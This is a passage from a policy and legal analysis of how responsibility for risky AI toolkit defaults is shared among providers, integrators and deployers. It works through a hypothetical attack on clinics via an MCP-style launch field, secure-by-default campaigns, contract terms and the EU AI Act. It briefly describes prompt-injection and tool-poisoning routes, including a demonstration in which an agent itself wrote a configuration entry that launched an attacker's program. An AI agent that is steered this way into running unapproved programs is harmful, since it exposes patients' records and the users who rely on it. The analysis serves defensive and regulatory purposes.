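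Rules that bind both companies work better because each can then rely on the other. In the last row of the table, both earn more than they do without a rule. A promise alone could not achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would gain by contributing less than it had agreed to.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that everybody obeys the rule, that safety is a single quantity, that the specialist can make up for anything the provider leaves out, and that costs rise steeply with each company's contribution. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a different model, in which several firms compete, pay the provider for access and reduce accidents by collecting more training data. In that model, a safety minimum for the downstream firms never reduces the provider's investment, so such a minimum can backfire but doesn't always.

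Tsoy does find another reason why providers may do too little. A provider's safety work helps every customer at once, so its value grows with the number of customers, but the provider recovers only part of that value through its fees. Tsoy's model concerns fairly small errors that more data can reduce, and neither model describes a software default. Still, the problem is probably worse for a free toolkit, which brings in no fees.

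### The result in the sample case

For the attack on the clinics alone, B could have prevented the harm at the least cost. Removing the field from its page and testing the result would have cost about 2,000 euros, compared with 50,300 euros for A to change the toolkit and B to adapt to the change. B also knew better than A what its page showed to strangers.

With the default, however, A is the cheapest cost avoider for the group if more than 20 integrators use the toolkit. A also knew about the danger for six months, while B may not have. By Hand's formula, both were careless. B passed up a 2,000-euro precaution that would have cut its expected loss by 7,200 euros. With 1,000 integrators, A passed up a change costing 350,000 euros in total that would have avoided expected losses of up to 8 million euros. An email to customers would have cost A almost nothing, but unlike a changed default,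 it would have protected only those who read it and acted.

A's reply to the researcher still made sense in narrow commercial terms. A would have paid the 50,000 euros itself, while most of the savings would have gone to integrators, clinics and patients who pay nothing for the toolkit. Unless a customer, a regulator or a court can make A bear some of the 400,000 euros, A has little financial reason to make the change, even though it would cost less overall.

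## Secure-by-default campaigns and the measured effect of changing defaults

Since 2023, government agencies in several countries have tried to persuade software makers to change risky defaults, even when the maker, like provider A, has little financial reason to. They want products to be secure by default, meaning the safe setting applies unless the customer deliberately changes it. The agencies can rarely force makers to change, so their case depends on whether safer defaults reduce harm.

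### What the agencies ask for

The US agency CISA and agencies from twelve other countries set out the argument in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, published in April 2023 and expanded that October. Its first principle is that makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes and judge themselves by those outcomes, not by their effort. "The responsibility should be placed upstream, with the manufacturers," the agencies write. They also apply the principles to makers of AI models and systems.

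The agencies mainly object to hardening guides, which list the steps customers must take to make a product safe. They say that such guides are often hard to find, many assume expert knowledge, and millions of customers repeat the same work at their own expense. Attackers can also read a guide to learn which features are weak. In a separate article on the principles, CISA says that staying safe should not depend on a customer's ability to "implement a complex hardening guide".

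The agencies want makers to publish a loosening guide instead of a hardening guide. The product ships with its restrictions on, and the guide explains which ones a customer may lift and the risks of doing so. The MCP project's advice to be careful with STDIO is a brief hardening guide. If the project had adopted OX Security's "dangerous mode" flag, its explanation of the flag would have been a loosening guide.

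After a breach, many makers point out that the customer had not switched on a security feature. CISA and its partners want them to say whether the feature would have prevented the breach, and to consider making it the default at no charge. The agencies would put security ahead of compatibility with older products, "even if it means causing breaking changes". They concede that such changes can disrupt customers' operations and that small makers may struggle to follow the advice.

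In May 2024 CISA turned part of this into a pledge with seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor login, fewer default passwords and more accurate CVE records. Cybersecurity Dive reports more than 250 signatories and calls their signing the programme's biggest accomplishment, while Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) puts the number at about 300. Signatories promised to show progress within a year, but each chose its own measure, so the results can't be added up. Amazon Web Services, for example, reported that customers turned on multi-factor login for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024, while it was starting to make this compulsory.

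The pledge barely covers a case like MCP's, because default passwords are the only risky default it sets a separate goal for. Google and Microsoft both signed it, and Google had been a signatory for eighteen months when it first called the reach of its API keys intended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the most direct statement about AI in its *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published with CISA and other agencies in November 2023. The guidelines note that companies using someone else's AI component usually cannot see enough of it to judge the risk, so component providers should "take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain". Providers should make the most secure option the default. If a risk remains, they should tell downstream users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

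In January 2025 the British government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Under the code, developers must tell the organisations that run a system about any threat they find but cannot resolve, and must supply security updates where possible. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223. These requirements bind only companies that choose to follow the code or the standard, or that have promised a customer they will.

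The latest guidance concerns AI agents, and it puts more of the work on the organisations that use them. The NSA (2026), which wrote it with CISA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, announced it on 30 April 2026. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the agencies ask developers and vendors to build in "fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms", and vendors and operators to set agents to stop and call a human when in doubt. They also recommend that agents use only approved tools in approved versions. But they advise organisations to fully understand and accept the risks of any component they include, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In a dispute over a risky default, an integrator could cite the passage on defaults, and the provider could as easily cite the advice to organisations.

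### What is binding

None of these documents creates a legal duty. CISA and its partners state that theirs "does not automatically serve as a regulatory document", and the guidance on agents carries a notice that it is not legal advice. A court or a customer could still use them as evidence of good practice.

Britain has made one part of the campaign compulsory. Since April 2024, its product security law has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet, with fines of up to 10 million pounds or 4% of worldwide revenue. The law does not cover software toolkits for developers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and includes rules on default settings.

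The newest American commitments are about how AI companies supervise themselves. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not out yet and are due by 31 January 2027. "Internal controls" normally means a company's own checks and approvals, not its product settings, but the standards might affect defaults indirectly, for instance if an auditor asked who had approved the reply to a security report.

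CISA has less capacity to promote secure defaults than it had in 2024. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead the campaign, resigned in April 2025. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), the agency has lost roughly a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and the president's next budget proposed further cuts of up to $707 million. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, describes the agency as still recovering from the losses.

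Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that CISA still wants software makers to remove recurring weaknesses at the source so that defenders carry less of the burden. Lord and Zabierek have started their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

### Five defaults that changed

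Early versions of MongoDB, a database that many websites use, accepted connections by default from any computer that could reach them and did not ask for a password. In 2014 the official Linux packages began to accept connections only from the same machine, and in 2017 the makers extended this default to every version they distribute. Administrators who kept the database and the website on separate machines then had to change the setting before the two could communicate.

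John Matherly, the founder of the search engine Shodan, counted nearly 30,000 open MongoDB databases in July 2015 and at least 35,000 that December. Many ran versions newer than the 2014 change. He suspected that owners had upgraded the software but kept their old configuration files. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 open databases and left ransom notes, and in 2020 somebody left notes on almost 23,000. These counts show that a safer default for new installations can leave a large problem in place for years. They don't prove that the change failed, because they don't measure how many databases would have been open without it.

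Amazon's S3 service keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets had always been private by default, but customers often made them public by mistake. Amazon added an optional block on public access in 2018 and turned it on by default for all new buckets in April 2023. Scripts that created a public bucket in one step stopped working until their authors added another step.

Datadog, a monitoring company, found in 2024 that the block covered 79% of its customers' buckets, up from 73% a year earlier. Yet the share of buckets that were public fell only from 1.5% to 1.48%. Some of the public buckets hold website images meant to be public, and others are older than the change. The block also does not address every method of attack. In January 2025 the security firm Halcyon described criminals who used stolen passwords to encrypt customers' files inside S3 and then demanded payment.

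For years criminals emailed Office documents containing harmful macros, which are small programs inside a document, and the recipient only had to click "Enable Content" to run them. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. It began the change in April, withdrew it in early July after customers complained, and resumed it later that month.

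The email security firm Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Most of that period came before the block reached ordinary users, so attackers were apparently reacting to the announcement and to an earlier restriction on an old type of Excel macro. Over the same months, campaigns using other file types, such as disc images and Windows shortcuts, rose by nearly 175%. Early in 2023 criminals turned to OneNote documents, and Microsoft had to restrict those too. The new default closed a very popular route, but Proofpoint's figures don't show whether fewer people became victims.

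**Google's automatic two-step verification.** Two-step verification requires users to confirm a login on a phone or with a code, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Few people turned it on themselves. In 2021 Google switched it on for more than 150 million users and required it of two million YouTube creators. In February 2022 the company reported that account takeovers among these users had fallen by 50%.

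This is the only one of the five changes for which the company published a figure for harm to users, but Google gave no details of how it made the comparison. Google also started with accounts that already had a recovery method, which limited lockouts but made the group unrepresentative. Its researchers suggested that the spread of multi-factor login was one reason attackers were stealing browser cookies, which let them take over a session after the user has logged in.

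PyTorch is the most widely used toolkit for building AI models. Its traditional file format can contain Python code, which runs when someone opens the file. In 2022 PyTorch added an option called "weights_only", which accepts the model's numbers and rejects most other content. The option was off by default until version 2.6, released in January 2025.

Many older model files contain other Python objects, and programs that opened them failed with an error. Developers could fix this by listing the objects they trusted or by turning the protection off, which took only a few words of code. In April 2025 the maintainers disclosed that attackers could run code in versions up to 2.5.1 even with the protection on, so developers who used it were still exposed until they upgraded. No one seems to have measured whether the new default reduced attacks.

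None of the five changes had a comparison group that kept the old default, so they are not experiments. Together they suggest that a new default works fastest when the company runs the service, as Google does, and can apply the change to existing users. The changes to MongoDB and PyTorch could reach only users who upgraded, and the same would be true of a change to MCP's toolkits.

### How often developers use optional protections

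A safe setting can be an option that developers choose rather than the default. Two studies from 2026 examined how this opt-in approach works for AI models downloaded from public platforms such as Hugging Face.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for code that named any of 16,977 models a security scanner had flagged as dangerous. They found 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects. One flagged model appeared in 449 projects. Developers had built 24 other models on it, and only four of those had moved to a safer file format. A mention does not prove that a program loads the model, and the most frequently mentioned model exists only for testing.

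The researchers then looked more closely at 289 models in Python code and identified 554 places where a program loaded one by a route that matched its particular danger. Only one of the 554 escaped the conditions for an attack. For 533 of these places, the danger was code hidden in the model file, and the lack of protection had two causes:

- In 261 places, the developer had omitted or turned off a protection that the library offered.
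- In 272 places, the library function offered no such protection.

Developers who write security code badly account for at most half of this. The rest could not have chosen the safe option where they were, because the library did not provide one. Nguyen and colleagues also found no code in the recurring patterns that checked where a model came from or whether somebody had altered it.

The figure of 261 probably overstates the present danger. The researchers counted a call to PyTorch's loading function as unprotected if the developer had not set `weights_only`. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has enabled that protection by default, so the same line of code is dangerous with an older version and much safer with a newer one. The study did not establish which version each project used. If many projects had upgraded, the new default protected people who never thought about the setting.

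Another option shows what happens when a safe default gets in the way. Transformers, a popular library for running AI models, will not run Python code written by a model's author unless the developer sets "trust_remote_code" to true. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted the models on five platforms that come with such code:

| Platform | Models with their own code | Share of all models | Main protection for users |
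|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.7% | Automatic scans and warnings |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.2% | Community guidelines |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.6% | A warning after download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | Maintainers review each contribution |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | A prompt asking whether to trust the source |

None of the platforms confines the code while it runs. The researchers identified the models mainly by labels and file names, so some of the models may also work without their own code.

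More than 98% of models on Hugging Face don't appear to need the dangerous setting, so leaving it off by default causes their users no trouble and protects them if an attacker adds code to one of those models. Developers who want one of the other models have to accept its code. The programs that Nguyen and colleagues studied turned the setting on in 48 places where they loaded a flagged model.

Siddiq and colleagues also read about 600 online discussions of these settings. Some developers believed that "trust_remote_code" only allowed the library to read descriptive information about a model. Others confused it with choosing a model's version. The people in these discussions had run into trouble, so misunderstandings may be rarer among developers generally. Still, the setting's frank name did not make its meaning clear to everybody, and a "dangerous mode" in MCP could be misunderstood too.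 Some developers refused to use the setting and copied or edited the model's files by hand, which left them to maintain that code themselves.

### When the FTC acted over insecure settings

The FTC has also used its power over unfair and deceptive practices against makers of consumer devices whose settings exposed their customers. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

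ASUS, a Taiwanese maker of computers and routers, settled a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over insecure router defaults in 2016. The routers let owners store files on an attached drive and reach them over the internet. According to the FTC's complaint, the default choice during set-up gave everyone on the internet access to the files without a password. Every router also came with "admin" as both user name and password. In February 2014 attackers gained access to the drives of more than 12,900 customers. ASUS had advertised its routers as protecting people from hackers. It agreed to run a security programme and accept independent audits for 20 years. The FTC had a strong case because the default was dangerous for ordinary buyers, the advertising contradicted it, and attackers had exploited it.

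In 2017 the FTC alleged that D-Link, another Taiwanese router maker, sold cameras with a built-in login, "guest" with the password "guest", and routers with well-known flaws. A federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had not identified anyone whose information had been improperly accessed. He let the FTC refile the claim with more facts, but it chose to continue with its claims about D-Link's advertising instead. In a 2019 settlement, D-Link agreed to a security programme and ten years of outside assessments, without paying anything or admitting wrongdoing.

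The district judge's ruling shows how hard it is for the agency to challenge a risky default before somebody has exploited it, when a change would do the most good. But the ruling does not bind other courts, and the statute mentions injury that is merely "likely". Both settlements also concerned consumer devices. A provider of developer tools could argue that its customers are professionals who can avoid the harm by reading the documentation, though the patients those customers serve cannot.

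### The result in the sample case

Under the agencies' principles, A handled the report badly. The caution that A added to its documentation is a hardening guide, whereas CISA would want the toolkit to refuse unlisted programs and A to explain the risks of lifting that restriction. The NCSC would accept that some risk remains but would expect A to tell B about it, and a new paragraph in the documentation does not ensure that B learns of it. B also went against the guidance on agents, which advises keeping them away from sensitive work, by connecting its assistant to patients' records.

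A changed default would probably have stopped the attacker, since B needed only a calendar and a database, and a short list could have covered both. But B would have had to install the new version during the six months, and Matherly's counts suggest that B might have kept its old settings. If the update had broken the assistant, B might also have turned the restriction off to get it working again, as some PyTorch users did.

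In the sample case, the cost comparison went against an upstream fix that misses more than about 31% of attacks. Google's change left about half of the account takeovers in place, so a fix that missed the same share would fail the comparison. But an attacker who wants a Google account can steal a cookie instead of a password, whereas the attacker on B's page had only the launch field. A toolkit that refuses unlisted programs should therefore stop a larger share of attacks than Google's change did, among integrators who install it and leave the restriction on. Nobody has measured how many integrators would do both.

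A can ignore all of this advice without breaking a law, and the FTC has no obvious reason to investigate an attack on European clinics. CISA and its partners advise buyers to write their security expectations into supplier contracts. B had little bargaining power over the toolkit because it paid nothing for it, but it does pay A for the hosted model.

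## What contracts between providers and integrators assign

Firm B pays provider A for the hosted model, so the two have a contract. Under the standard contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the integrator bears nearly all the risk of an intended default.

### The shared-responsibility model

When companies began moving their computing to cloud services, it was unclear whether they or the cloud company would be responsible for a break-in. The industry settled on the shared-responsibility model, in which the cloud company secures the machines and the software that divides them among customers, and each customer secures its own data, user accounts, settings and applications. Customers that rent bare machines have the most to secure, and those that only use finished software have the least.

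Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, an opinion article from April 2026, proposes the same division for AI. Its author's company had reported flaws in several AI tools, and vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws were not their problem. Vendors that offer tool integrations would have to confine outside tools and limit their permissions. An organisation that builds its own application on a model would be responsible for the application's design.

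In the sample case, this makes both companies responsible, B for its web page and A for the tool integration. The proposal has no rule for dividing the cost between them.

AI models also make the division of responsibility less clear. Text that arrives through a customer's page can steer the provider's hosted model, whereas a customer's careless web form on an ordinary cloud service does not change how the provider's machines behave. How easily the text steers the model depends on how the provider trained it. Shaikh and Montaruli found large differences between models in their tests of poisoned tools.

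The shared responsibility model handles defaults poorly even without AI. It makes settings the customer's job, although the provider chooses the defaults and most customers never change them. Microsoft could therefore describe the exposed Power Apps portals as a matter of customer configuration. The model fits the case of Google's API keys even worse, because the customers had changed nothing.

### Three providers' terms

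The shared-responsibility model is only a way of explaining who does what, so an integrator needs the terms it accepted to enforce anything. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its interfaces and "all related Anthropic tools". OpenAI published a services agreement for business customers in May 2025, and its *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products. Google (2021) has general terms for all its programming interfaces, and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) add rules for its AI models.

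Several of the clauses are indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's costs if an outsider sues it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, including Gemini terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's duty to protect data | Guards customers' content with at least reasonable care | Follows its published security measures | Handles paid customers' prompts under a data-processing agreement |
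| Customer's security duties | Answers for all activity under its account | Answers for all activity under its account, including through its own applications | Keeps keys confidential and makes commercially reasonable efforts to protect users' data |
| Outputs | Customer judges whether they suit its use and warns users about errors | Customer is solely responsible for their use | Customer is responsible for their use and chooses the safety settings |
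| Warranty on how the service works | None | It matches the documentation in all material respects | None |
| Cap on what the provider pays | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Six months' fees for the interface concerned |
| Provider's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims over its inputs or forbidden uses | Claims over its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Claims over misuse, its content or a breach of the terms |

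ConductAtlas archives companies' terms, and its *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the January 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement. The exceptions to the cap are the same as in 2025: gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's own bills.

Of the three, only OpenAI promises anything about how its service works, and that warranty gives customers little protection against a default that OpenAI intended and documented. If the documentation describes a feature as starting any program it is given, OpenAI does not breach the warranty when the feature does so. The customer would have a claim only if the documentation had promised something safer, such as a list of approved programs.

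The caps also apply to claims other than breach of contract. Anthropic's cap covers negligence and strict product liability, even for damage it could foresee, and Anthropic excludes lost data and lost profits altogether. If OpenAI fails to follow its own security measures, the customer may claim indirect losses that the agreement otherwise excludes, but the total still cannot exceed a year's fees unless one of the exceptions applies.

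The indemnities favour the provider. If a clinic's patients sued OpenAI over an integrator's application, the integrator would have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees, even if it was not at fault. This indemnity covers any claim "related to" the application, and the cap does not limit it. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower and applies only to claims involving the customer's data or a forbidden use. Anthropic and OpenAI cover their customers only against claims over intellectual property, such as copyright. OpenAI withdraws its cover for outputs if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature, so an integrator that leaves an optional protection off may lose the cover. Google's terms for the Gemini API do not promise this cover, but Google Cloud lists Gemini among the models that carry an additional indemnity when customers use them through Vertex AI.

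The terms for agents place responsibility on the customer. Google makes developers "solely responsible" for the tasks an agent performs and for deciding which systems it can reach. OpenAI has a similar rule for its Dots agents and expects users to set limits and review what the agents do.

Google's terms also require developers to keep their keys confidential, which conflicts with its past instructions telling Maps developers to paste the key into a public page. A Maps customer accused of breaching confidentiality could defend itself, because terms in an API's documentation are part of the contract and the more specific terms prevail. Recovering charges run up by someone who stole the key would be harder, since Google excludes liability for "financial losses" where the law permits.

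### What other buyers get

A customer with more bargaining power can get better terms. In the agreement that the US General Services Administration approved for federal buyers in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the requirement that the customer indemnify it. Bargaining power is only part of the explanation, because American law generally bars agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. OpenAI also lifted the liability cap for fraud, for death or injury caused by negligence, and wherever the law forbids a limit. The warranty stayed the same, as did the twelve-month cap in all other cases.

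In March 2025, Stanford's CodeX centre published figures from TermScout, a contract-analysis company, showing that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and 33% offer an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Only 17% of the contracts included a warranty that the product matches its documentation, so OpenAI's modest promise is better than most. These figures come from one company's collection of contracts and predate the current terms.

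ConductAtlas counts clauses "of this type" at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks. That is weaker evidence about AI vendors because the sample includes the retailer Target and the telehealth company Teladoc. The category also seems very broad, since the examples ConductAtlas gives are ordinary disclaimers rather than exceptions to a cap.

### The licence on a free toolkit

A free toolkit usually comes with a licence like those of OpenSSL and Log4j, which disclaim warranties and liability. The MIT licence, one of the most common, does so in a few lines and without exceptions. The Apache licence makes an exception where the law imposes liability, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

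A licence of this kind gives an integrator even fewer assurances than the commercial terms, but it also imposes fewer obligations. B does not have to indemnify anyone for using the toolkit and may read and change the code, whereas all three providers forbid customers to reverse engineer the hosted service.

When one company supplies both a paid model and a free toolkit, it may be unclear which document governs the toolkit. Google treats an open-source licence as a separate agreement, which prevails where it expressly replaces the general terms. OpenAI lets the licence add to the customer's rights in the open-source component, but the agreement's disclaimers still cover downloaded software. An Anthropic customer could argue that a free toolkit is one of the "related tools" in the commercial terms. If that argument succeeded, Anthropic might be liable for up to a year's fees instead of nothing.

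A cap based on fees also limits liability to zero when the customer paid no fees. Google Cloud instead caps its liability for free services and software at 5,000 dollars, according to ConductAtlas. The amount is small, but it shows that a large company can accept some liability for free software.

### What "use with caution" does

A warning in the documentation supports the provider's argument that the integrator knew about the danger and chose to go ahead. The integrator can no longer easily claim surprise, and has to explain to its own customers why it ignored the warning. A warning that the integrator reads in time may also prevent the attack.

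A warning in a provider's documentation can also become a contractual duty. OpenAI requires customers to use its interfaces only in accordance with the documentation, and Google counts terms in the documentation as part of the contract. If a provider with such a clause wrote "never let users choose the program", an integrator that let them choose would be in breach and might owe the provider an indemnity. "Use with caution" is too vague to have that effect, because an integrator could say it had been cautious, and the provider would have to show what caution required.

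A added its caution after the researcher's report, so an integrator that had already installed the toolkit had no reason to read the page again. Providers' notice rules may weaken this argument. Anthropic's customers, for example, agree that it may communicate with them by email, through its dashboard or on its website. But a formal notice under the terms takes effect only when the customer receives it, and a paragraph in a toolkit's documentation looks more like ordinary guidance than a notice.

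The warning also proves that the provider knew of the danger. Under terms like OpenAI's, which lift the liability cap for gross negligence, an integrator could argue that leaving a known danger in place for months was grossly negligent. The provider would reply that it had considered the report, had reasons for the design and had told its users. Gross negligence is hard to prove, and a provider that considered the risk and published a warning has a respectable defence, even if its decision was poor.

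### Why providers cap their liability

A provider's main argument for a liability cap is that it cannot see or price every use. A game developer and a hospital can send a model the same amount of text and pay the same fee, although a failure at the hospital could cost thousands of times more. Without a cap, the provider would have to investigate each customer or charge the game developer for the hospital's risk. Anthropic's terms describe the limits as "an essential basis of the bargain".

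Providers also exclude some high-risk uses. Google bans uses in which a failure could lead to death or injury, and its Gemini terms forbid use "in clinical practice". OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating illness. If customers obey these exclusions, the price does not have to cover some of the largest losses.

Customers reply that they cannot inspect or change the product. An integrator can test a hosted model but cannot examine how the provider trained it, and the contract forbids reverse engineering. The provider can also change the service, and usually the terms, on short notice. The integrator therefore carries a risk that it cannot measure or reduce at the source.

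Both arguments are much stronger for a hosted model than for a toolkit with a risky default. B could have read A's toolkit and restricted the launch field, so it cannot complain that the product was closed. The researcher had told A that the default was dangerous to anyone who exposed the field, so A did not need to know anything about B's clinics to recognise the danger.

### Limits on what the terms can exclude

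A's terms do not bind the patients, and neither would an open-source licence, so A cannot use the liability cap against them. EU product liability law also forbids makers from excluding their liability to injured people. The patients cannot enforce the contract either. OpenAI's and Google's terms both rule out rights for third parties.

Consumers have strong protection against unfair standard terms in the EU, but B is a business, and these services are for business use. Whether the law protects B depends on which country's law governs the contract:

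- German courts review standard terms even between businesses, and generally reject a clause that excludes liability for gross negligence.
- In the United Kingdom, a business that limits its liability through its own standard terms usually has to show that the limit is reasonable.
- Irish law lets a business exclude the usual duty to provide a service with skill and care, as long as the contract does so expressly.

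Anthropic and OpenAI both choose Irish law for customers in the EU. A German integrator that accepts those terms may lose the benefit of the stricter German rules, because European law normally respects a choice of law between businesses.

Article 13 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes unfair terms unenforceable when one business imposes them on another, whatever the size of either. A term is always unfair if it excludes or limits liability for intentional acts or gross negligence. But the article covers only terms about access to data and its use, or about liability and remedies for breaking data-related obligations. A cap on liability for damage from a toolkit that starts the wrong program is not covered, unless the claim is also about such an obligation. The weaker business must also have tried to negotiate the term and failed, which B has not done if it only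 clicked "accept".

### The result in the sample case

Suppose B pays A 500 euros a month for the hosted model. If only the contract counts, B probably recovers none of the 400,000 euros from A. A broke no promise about the toolkit, the default worked as documented, and the toolkit's licence also excludes liability.

Even if B showed a breach, it would still bear almost all of the loss because of the cap. A would owe at most 6,000 euros, or 1.5% of the loss, under a twelve-month cap like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and at most 3,000 euros under Google's six-month cap. The exclusion of lost data might reduce either amount to zero. Anthropic's European customers must also bring disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin, which would probably cost B more than it could win.

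B could try to escape the cap in OpenAI's terms by proving gross negligence. It could not do this under Anthropic's terms unless the governing law overrode the clause. Google's terms might weaken B's position, because A could argue that a product for clinics breaks the ban on clinical use. B should win that argument, because booking appointments is administration, not treatment.

B could also owe more than its own loss, because an indemnity like OpenAI's would require B to pay A's damages and legal costs if the clinics or patients sued A as well. Whether B could pass any of its loss on to the clinics would depend on its contract with them.

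A more useful clause for B would require A to email its customers whenever it closes a security report as intended behaviour. Customers paying 6,000 euros a year are unlikely to get a special clause, but a large cloud company or a public buyer could ask for one, and A might then find it easier to email all its customers.

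## The duties of model providers, system providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

A's contract with B cannot release either company from its duties under the EU AI Act, which public authorities enforce. But the Act places duties on the companies behind AI models and AI systems. A toolkit that starts programs is not a model and, on its own, is probably not a system either. The Act's detailed security rules also will not apply before December 2027.

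### Roles under the Act

The definition printed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page describes an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe general-purpose AI models as models that were trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

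A is therefore the provider of a model, and B is the provider of a system, the booking assistant, even though it relies on A's model. The definition of a provider in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* applies whether or not the company charges for its product. The clinics are deployers, a role that covers all use except personal, non-professional use under the definition in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*.

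One company can have several roles. Anthropic is the provider of both its models and Claude Code, a system built on them. A clinic that paid a developer for an assistant and ran it under the clinic's own name would be both provider and deployer.

Sending text to A's model does not make B a model provider. Under the guidelines, a company that retrains someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few integrators use close to that much.

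### What model providers must tell integrators

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model provider to give companies that intend to build the model into their systems enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Open-source models whose weights and architecture are public are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

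Annex XII lists the minimum content, and two items come close to requiring a toolkit. The provider must describe how the model interacts with outside software, if it does, and the technical means an integrator needs to build the model into a system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools.

A could reply that nobody needs its toolkit, since B could have written its own connections. Even if the toolkit counts, the annex requires a description of the tool but does not mention its settings. The "limitations" in Article 53 are also limitations of the model. One of these is how easily hidden instructions can steer a model, and Shaikh and Montaruli's tests suggest that an integrator could learn a lot from such information. But A's toolkit would start any program it is given even with another company's model, so that behaviour comes from the toolkit, not the model.

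Most large providers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Under the transparency chapter, signatories promise to answer integrators' requests for further information they need about the model, normally within 14 days. B could have written to A, but only usefully if it had known what to ask.

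Signing the Code does not prove that a provider complies. According to the preamble of the EU's amending law of July 2026, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

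Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. The attack on firm B does not involve the model, so it falls outside the definition, even though the definition also mentions harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which seems to describe a dangerous default in a popular toolkit.

In OX Security's demonstration with Windsurf, the agent itself added the configuration file entry that started the attacker's program. The Code's safety chapter lists a model's access to tools among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a signatory that assesses whether its model could carry out cyberattacks should consider which programs the model can start, and with whose permission. That could lead a provider to restrict its own agents, but it would not oblige the provider to restrict a toolkit that other people use with other models.

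Google's API keys come closer to falling under the cybersecurity duty because they gave access to Gemini itself, which a regulator could call unauthorised access to a model. Google could answer that anyone can buy access to Gemini, so a copied key gave nobody a dangerous capability they could not have bought. The customers lost private files and money, and Article 55 does not deal directly with either.

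### High-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications or deciding which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Others are parts of regulated products such as medical devices. A booking assistant is probably in neither group. The amending law clarifies that an AI system used only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component of a product unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

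Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add controls for the risks that remain, and must also inform the deployer. A provider that could have shipped a safer default therefore could not rely only on a warning in the documentation.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. The duty falls on the provider of the finished system, so an integrator cannot avoid it by blaming a supplier's toolkit. A system that meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on software products, generally counts as meeting the Article 15 requirement too.

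Deployers have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they see a serious risk, they must stop using the system and tell the provider. These duties don't require a clinic to inspect code, but a clinic that ignored warnings of strange activity would risk breaching them.

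### When an integrator or deployer takes over

The text in the European Commission's *Article 25* makes another company the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name on the system. A contract may assign the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

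A clinic could accidentally become the provider of a high-risk system. If its staff began using B's booking assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first, the clinic would take on all the duties that B would otherwise have had. B would no longer be the provider, but it would still have to help the clinic comply unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

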